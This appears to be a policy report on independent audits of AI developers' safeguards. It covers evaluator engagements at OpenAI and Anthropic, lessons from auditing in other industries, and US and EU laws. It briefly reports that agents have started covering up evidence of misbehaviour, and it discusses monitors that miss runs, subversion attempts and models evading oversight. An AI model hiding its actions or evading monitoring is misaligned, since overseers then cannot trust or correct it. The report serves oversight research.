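OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out the three accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access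 for her job and later couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what agents think. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his objection to the stated reason: "talking to METR was my job."

OpenAI disputes all this. It says an investigation found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

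The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI made general accusations and said it would keep individual employment matters private, while the researchers had an interest in defending themselves. Korbak and Balesni also said they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced four assessors, including METR.

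The effect on other employees could still damage an audit. An OpenAI engineer who reads these accounts can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are forbidden, so the safest response is to say as little as possible. An assessor would then have trouble telling whether the engineer was holding back or had nothing to report.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe models during training, follow decisions about development and release, and speak directly to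 staff. As described, this access is much broader than what OpenAI's assessors get, though Anthropic says many details are unsettled.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Together, that would average at least $400 million a year, compared with METR's $71 million in commitments. The partners haven't said how much of their investment will pay for work inside Anthropic.

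Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. The Accenture deal isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promises to name more evaluators and says Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

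The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025 they set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 employees to help clients adopt Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

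Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt the models it evaluates. If Faculty found a serious weakness in Claude's safeguards, publishing it could hurt sales in another part of Accenture. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, said in a published letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture clearly does not meet that standard. Its knowledge of how large companies use AI has some value, but it could contribute that knowledge as an adviser to a more independent evaluator.

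### Which engagements examine safeguards

Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic still mostly examine the models themselves. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed government institutes, METR, Apollo and the testing company Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said it had given assessors early and final versions of its o3 model. OpenAI also gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without its guardrails (METR, 2026). This access came under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve METR's public summary.

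| Engagement | What it mainly examines |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, published March 2026 | Safeguards: some internal monitoring and security systems |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Safeguards: the monitor for internal agents |
| METR at Anthropic, published November | How much AI speeds up the company's research |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Mostly models and their training, with one claim about detection |
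| METR at OpenAI, first assessment | The model's behaviour, and what tests and monitors missed |
| METR at OpenAI, second assessment | Safeguards, if the preliminary agreement goes ahead |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of its models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Both models and safeguards |

In a test much like the summer pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Both exercises uncovered new flaws with one or two researchers in about three weeks, so more tests of this kind would probably be worthwhile. In October, METR argued that tools for observing agents should count as security-critical infrastructure because agents have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

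The November report on Anthropic shows that embedded work can be valuable without being a safeguard audit. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the heavily redacted report suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. Policymakers need to know about such a speed-up, but the finding doesn't show whether anyone could stop a misbehaving agent.

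These engagements also leave gaps in the evidence on operating effectiveness. METR's first assessment at OpenAI comes fairly close to filling them, since METR will have the monitoring records for a whole training run, but it covers only that run. Apollo's claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use depends on the monitor's coverage, because an attempt in an unmonitored run could go unrecorded. Apollo would need OpenAI's full list of runs to rule that out, but it has access only to agreed models and periods.

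Accenture has the broadest remit. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which could include checking who approved each change to a classifier and whether a monitor ran all year. Accenture is therefore the assessor best placed to do a full safeguard audit, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest customers.

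## Who checks the auditors

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to go easy on it, even without a business partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. Suppose two firms bid to audit a developer's monitor, and one is known for failing monitors that were down for a weekend. The developer can hire the other. It never has to ask for a favourable report, because both firms know which reputation wins contracts. The lenient firm can also charge less, since an auditor who has already decided on the conclusion can skip most of the testing.

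A contract that forbids payment by result doesn't remove this pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on its findings. Evaluators that take no money from developers, such as METR, therefore face similar pressure over access.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor each year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with strict rules. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban any that filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than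 it cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably took none.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system, and the other half got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees (about $900), while plants in the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
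- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. When the engineers measured again, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

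The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than plants in the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% fall. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

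Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the regulator's penalties fell mainly on extreme violations. It rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it threatened or took such action in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed what plants did only where a bad report had serious consequences.

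The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor.

Gujarat nevertheless adopted only some of the reforms. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but still had no on-site re-checks four years later. Two other states studied the scheme and kept rules that let plants certify themselves.

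### Applying this to a few AI developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and few evaluators who can attack a well-defended classifier. A random draw from such a small pool would often pick a team that lacks the right skills or recently worked for the developer.

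Occasional re-checks also deter less when there are few audits. If each audit has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies 15 a year has a 96% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁵), while one who falsifies two a year has a 36% chance. Re-checking part of every audit would fix this, and is practical when there are so few.

Red-team results are also harder to re-check than measurements from a chimney, which a second engineer can repeat with the same instrument. Two red teams may get different results even if both are honest, and the developer may have retrained the classifier between the tests. Records are easier to re-check. If an auditor reports that staff answered 98% of alerts on time, someone else can count the same alerts.

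Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that would suit AI well, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An overseer could disconnect a monitor from a test cluster or add a forged approval to a copy of the change records. An auditor who misses the change probably did not look closely enough.

The remaining difference is enforcement. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off power or water to about one plant in ten. An honest report on a weak safeguard will change little if nobody is prepared to act on it.

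### A public board that inspects auditors

Financial auditors in the United States have had a public overseer since the collapse of Enron, an energy company that hid its debts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board sets standards for the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them. The audited companies still choose and pay their auditors.

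Inspections are useful only if the inspected firm doesn't know what inspectors will examine. Institutional Investor's *SEC* reports that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits it inspected for 2013 at the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG then hired one of the board's inspectors, who allegedly copied the board's inspection plans before he left. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that the leaks let KPMG partners revise their audit files before inspectors saw them. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for using the leaked data and for cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

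AI evaluation would be even more exposed to this kind of leak, because developers, evaluators and any future overseer would all recruit from the same small group. It would help to require a cooling-off period for inspectors and to choose which evidence to re-check only after the auditor has handed in a sealed copy of the file.

The board also depends on politicians' goodwill. The SEC appoints and removes its members and approves its standards and budget. According to Ho's *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*, the SEC's chair forced out the head of the board in 2025, the same year lawmakers proposed abolishing it. *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (Thomson Reuters, 2026) reports that the board's new chair is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the firms the board inspects. The board's 2026 budget fell by 9.4%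 to $362.1 million, most of which comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026).

Improving audits can make it easier to justify cutting the inspector's budget. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* that audit quality kept improving in the board's 2025 inspections. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member asked why falling deficiency rates shouldn't lead to a smaller budget and staff. One reason is that the inspections may be causing the rates to fall.

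Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the board plans to look less at individual audit files and more at how firms control their own quality. That may save time, but a firm with excellent procedures can still approve bad accounts, and an overseer who rarely opens the files is less likely to notice.

### Private bodies that certify products

European regulators learned from a scandal over breast implants how little a review of procedures can reveal. In the EU, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has judged competent. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, much as makers of cryptographic modules pay the laboratories that test their products for FIPS 140-3.

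The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. Its inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. The inspectors never tested an implant or examined the purchase records, which might have shown how little medical silicone PIP was buying. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. By then about 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

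In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records, but had to act on signs of trouble. New EU rules now require surprise visits at least once every five years, and authorities examine the notified bodies more closely.

National authorities had approved TÜV Rheinland as competent, but PIP still deceived it. Accreditation shows that an auditor can do the work, but somebody also has to check whether it did so in a particular case. A safeguard auditor who announces every visit would be as easy to fool as PIP's inspectors, because the developer could connect an idle monitor the day before. The equivalent of PIP's purchase records might be the developer's computing bill, since a monitor that checked every agent all year would have used a lot of computing power.

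### A regulator that delegates to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. The engineers know the aircraft better than any official could, and the agency could never hire enough people to replace them. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who worked under this arrangement.

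Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't know about the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded reported undue pressure. These employees had a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve them individually.

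The FAA relied on Boeing to point out which changes deserved attention. AI developers are in a similar position to Boeing when they grade their own safeguard tests and report the results to outsiders. Some delegation is unavoidable, since only the developer's engineers fully understand the systems, but the overseer should decide which changes the developer has to report and should itself check the change log.

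### Relying parties that withdraw trust

Browser makers can punish a bad certificate authority without waiting for a regulator. A browser shows a warning if it doesn't trust the authority that vouched for a site's identity. Browser makers are relying parties, meaning they act on the conclusions of the auditors who examine certificate authorities.

In the summer of 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google and intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't warn the public. In late August an Iranian user reported a browser warning, and Google, Mozilla and Microsoft began removing DigiNotar from their browsers within days. The company went bankrupt in September. Investigators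 found outdated software, weak passwords and no antivirus protection on important servers, all of which competent security auditors should have noticed.

The punishment was quick and severe, but it came after the harm and caused trouble for others. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own services, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request. A customer who has built a business on one AI model would hesitate in the same way.

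Browser makers have since started to judge auditors too. In 2016, after misconduct by the Chinese certificate authority WoSign, Mozilla announced that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. Insurers, government buyers and large customers could likewise reject reports from an AI auditor whose earlier reports proved wrong. Errors would be harder for them to discover, because a monitor that was off for a month leaves no trace outside the company, while a fraudulent certificate is visible to anyone who receives it.

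### An accreditation programme and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would be a private non-profit that sets standards, accredits auditors, and fines them or withdraws their accreditation after serious violations. Governments would have the final say on its standards. Because it would be private, it could offer higher salaries than a government agency and so compete with AI companies for staff. It might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

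The proposal includes two protections against capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the people it should control. Many of the board's members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would share the power to appoint and remove them. Sharing that power would prevent any single official from replacing the whole leadership, which the SEC's chair could do at the PCAOB.

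A separate accreditation programme would certify people in basic audit skills and in specialities such as biosecurity or information security. Organisations would qualify through their certified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under a qualified lead auditor, which would help a small profession grow. Lead auditors could not own shares in the developer or have recently worked for it, though a recent employee could contribute to a narrow technical task.

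Accreditation alone would achieve little, as Gujarat's certified but dishonest auditors showed. Repeating audits is more promising because it tests the auditor's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want funders to start paying now for independent studies of audit quality, including studies of whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. These studies need no new law, and their results would show how much to trust a single audit.

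The new body would probably face lawsuits. In September 2026, the PCAOB won one over its disciplinary proceedings against two auditors, according to *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026). In November, it created a "Super Intelligence Unit" in its enforcement division, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026). Despite its name, the unit belongs to a body that polices accounting firms, so it does not fill the gap that Brundage and colleagues describe.

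### Who should pay

Brundage and colleagues list several parties besides the developer that could pay for audits, including insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy. They don't choose among them because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers seem attractive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer can cap or exclude coverage for the worst disasters, which gives it less reason to pay for an audit of the safeguards against them.

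*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund. Each leading developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different developer after a set period.

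This would copy two parts of the Gujarat reform, in that someone other than the audited company would choose the auditor, and the auditor would be paid from a pool. The amounts also look sufficient. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2, the level at which auditors compare policies with practice, costs $1 million or more. At the top of the range, one developer's contribution would pay for dozens of these audits.

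The fund's weakness is that contributions would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked a report could threaten to leave, and the fund's managers would know it. The PCAOB's fee, by contrast, is compulsory, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could start the fund, which would give the industry some influence from the beginning.

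### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating problem

Other proposals keep competition between auditors and have the government oversee them. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes two versions, one from the non-profit Fathom and one from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license independent verification organisations to judge whether developers meet them. A developer that volunteered for the scheme would choose a licensed organisation, and certification would protect the developer from some kinds of legal liability. An organisation could lose its licence if its clients failed to achieve the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark would also let these organisations impose meaningful penalties on their clients, which Fathom's version leaves out.

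Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks this would fail. Developers want quick, cheap approval, so each verifier would apply the lowest standard the government permits and compete on speed and price. Customers often restrain this kind of race in other markets, as when someone buying a building wants it to survive a fire. But the buyer of an AI model would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster it causes, and may even prefer a developer whose verifier asks for few restrictions.

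His main comparison is with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. The commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The agencies had government recognition, as the verifiers would, but the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. An agency that had insisted on strict ratings during the boom would have lost its customers at once.

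Other research supports the comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The proponents answer that a verifier can lose its licence if it does poor work. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also argues that verifiers working to government standards could keep technical findings separate from politics. Competition gives verifiers a reason to develop better tests, and private firms can hire specialists whom a government would struggle to attract. Brundage and colleagues likewise favour a broad pool of auditors because it encourages innovation and avoids relying on a single organisation's judgement.

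The threat to revoke a verifier's licence is credible only if the government can see bad outcomes soon enough. That could work for common harms such as fraud, where a regulator can count cases each year. It works poorly for a biological attack, which may happen once or never. A careless verifier could keep a perfect record for a decade, as the rating agencies did well until house prices fell. The government would have to judge verifiers on intermediate evidence, such as the results of planted faults and repeated audits. The legal protection adds to the danger. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

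Scholl is right about what happens when developers choose their verifiers, but he goes too far when he says that random assignment would destroy the incentive to innovate. In Gujarat, auditors couldn't compete for clients, but they earned more if their readings were accurate. An AI overseer could likewise get auditors to compete on accuracy by paying more, or giving more work, to those who find planted faults and whose conclusions hold up when others repeat the tests.

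### A possible chain of oversight

These cases suggest an arrangement in which the developer neither chooses nor pays its auditor, and somebody checks the overseer too.

| | The developer's auditor | The oversight body |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The oversight body, from accredited auditors with the right skills and no recent ties to the developer | Several governments, which each choose some board members, mostly from outside AI and auditing |
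| Who pays it | A fund that collects a compulsory levy from developers; the fee is fixed before work starts | The same levy, with a budget set for several years |
| Who inspects it | The oversight body, which repeats part of every audit and plants faults | National audit offices, which publish their findings |
| Who can remove it | The oversight body; insurers and customers can also refuse its reports | The appointing governments acting together, for stated misconduct |

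Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's monitor covered every training run last year. The oversight body chooses a few weeks at random, compares the monitor's records with the computing bills, and finds a run that the monitor didn't cover. It asks the auditor for an explanation. If the auditor missed the run, the auditor loses some of next year's work. If the auditor knew and kept quiet, the auditor loses its accreditation, and the oversight body tells everyone who relied on the report.

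A developer could still object to an auditor over a specific conflict of interest or security risk, but the oversight body would decide. Random assignment would make sense only among qualified auditors, and some specialities may have just one or two. In those cases, the oversight body would have to rely mainly on the re-checks. An auditor should also move to another developer every few years, with some overlap so that the new team can learn the systems.

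Most of this needs legislation, especially the levy and the power to remove auditors. Developers could start without it by paying several years' contributions in advance into a fund they don't control. The fund could choose auditors for all of them, and a developer that disliked its first audit report couldn't withdraw its money.

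## What laws and agreements require

In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest towards making outside audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the act with the frontier AI laws of California and New York, neither of which requires independent audits.

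### The Illinois audit

SB 315's audit rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company handles catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that such a model evades oversight.

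The auditor checks whether the company has met these duties, including whether it follows its own framework. The audit therefore covers safeguards only as far as the framework describes them. If the company commits in its framework to having a monitor cover every agent and staff answer alerts within 30 minutes, the auditor can check both commitments against a year of records. If it commits only to "appropriate monitoring", it might still comply even if the monitor was off for months. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

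Auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act gives them no explicit right to interview staff, attack a classifier or send test requests to the live system. Without those rights, an auditor could count the alerts that staff answered late but couldn't measure how many dangerous actions the monitor missed.

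The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But the Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic, one of its main business partners. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for AI safeguards.

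The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets or security, so officials may not learn which safeguard failed. The developer must describe and justify what it removed.

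A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those would be small sums for a company with billions in revenue. The Act has no penalty for a careless auditor, and nobody accredits auditors or repeats their work. The compulsory fee that developers pay covers the state's administrative costs, not the audits.

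Like California's law, SB 315 doesn't protect staff who tell an outside auditor about a danger. An engineer who reported a disabled monitor to the auditor would have to look for protection in other laws.

### California and New York

DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, except on audits. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. Before releasing a model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could probably comply by saying so. Earlier drafts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement from both.

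The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalties match those in Illinois, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Attorneys general enforce all three laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits for violations, and that California lets employees sue over retaliation. A customer harmed by a weak safeguard would have to rely on other laws.

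Two California bills from 2025 concerned AI auditors. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, set rules for their conduct, and given people a way to report misconduct. Neither bill, as proposed in 2025, would have required frontier developers to commission audits. AB 1405 would have complemented a law like SB 315, which requires audits but provides almost no oversight of auditors.

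### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would go further than Illinois by having a developer's measures assessed for adequacy. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill defines a large developer as one that has trained a model above the same 10²⁶ threshold and, over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a well-funded company with few products. For example, a developer that spends $2 billion and earns $60 million would need a federal audit but would be exempt in Illinois.

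Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). These requirements would make it harder for a developer to pass an audit by promising very little.

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would continuously assess whether the developer's governance, monitoring and mitigations were good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

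The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weak because a developer with a very useful model could use it to justify a poor safeguard. The verifier would also have to estimate the model's value to society, which has little to do with whether a monitor works. A maximum tolerable failure rate, which engineers use for shutdown systems, would be easier to check.

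The licensing rules are more carefully designed. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate mitigations, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing, but it might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would bury the important ones. The developer would still choose its own verifier, so the pressure Scholl describes towards lenient verifiers would remain.

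Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost ten times the Illinois maximum for one repeat violation. But the bill would prevent states from imposing their own frontier safety duties, including the Illinois audit. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the first federal audits would be due in early 2028, about when the Illinois audits were supposed to begin.

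That looks unlikely for the present version. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only weaker state laws, so it would probably preserve the Illinois audit if that audit proved stricter. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

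Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Audits have support in the industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lets a public authority send its own experts to examine a model, but it does not require a yearly audit. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber attacks. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, while developers of models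 already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer should have independent outsiders evaluate each model in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

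- The model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the full assessment.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, though a developer could qualify for it after a half-hearted search. Outside evaluators examine the model before release and don't check whether its safeguards ran all year. Other parts of the chapter come closer to a safeguard audit. Developers should test whether mitigations work as planned and how someone could get around or disable them. They should also assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board assurance about the whole process, with outside help "as appropriate". Developers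 send the European AI Office a report on each model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through programming interfaces or to its source code. The developer doesn't choose these experts, which avoids the main conflict of interest in the American laws. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

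The Commission can use this power when it sees a reason to, but it does not have to inspect anyone regularly. Coverage of internal models is also weak. The Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the market, and its preamble excludes some that they use only internally. The Code covers the development of models that a signatory plans to release, but a research agent that never becomes a product may not be covered. Illinois requires the framework to cover such an agent.

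### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer than any of these laws to requiring a test of operating effectiveness, but it isn't binding. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
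2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

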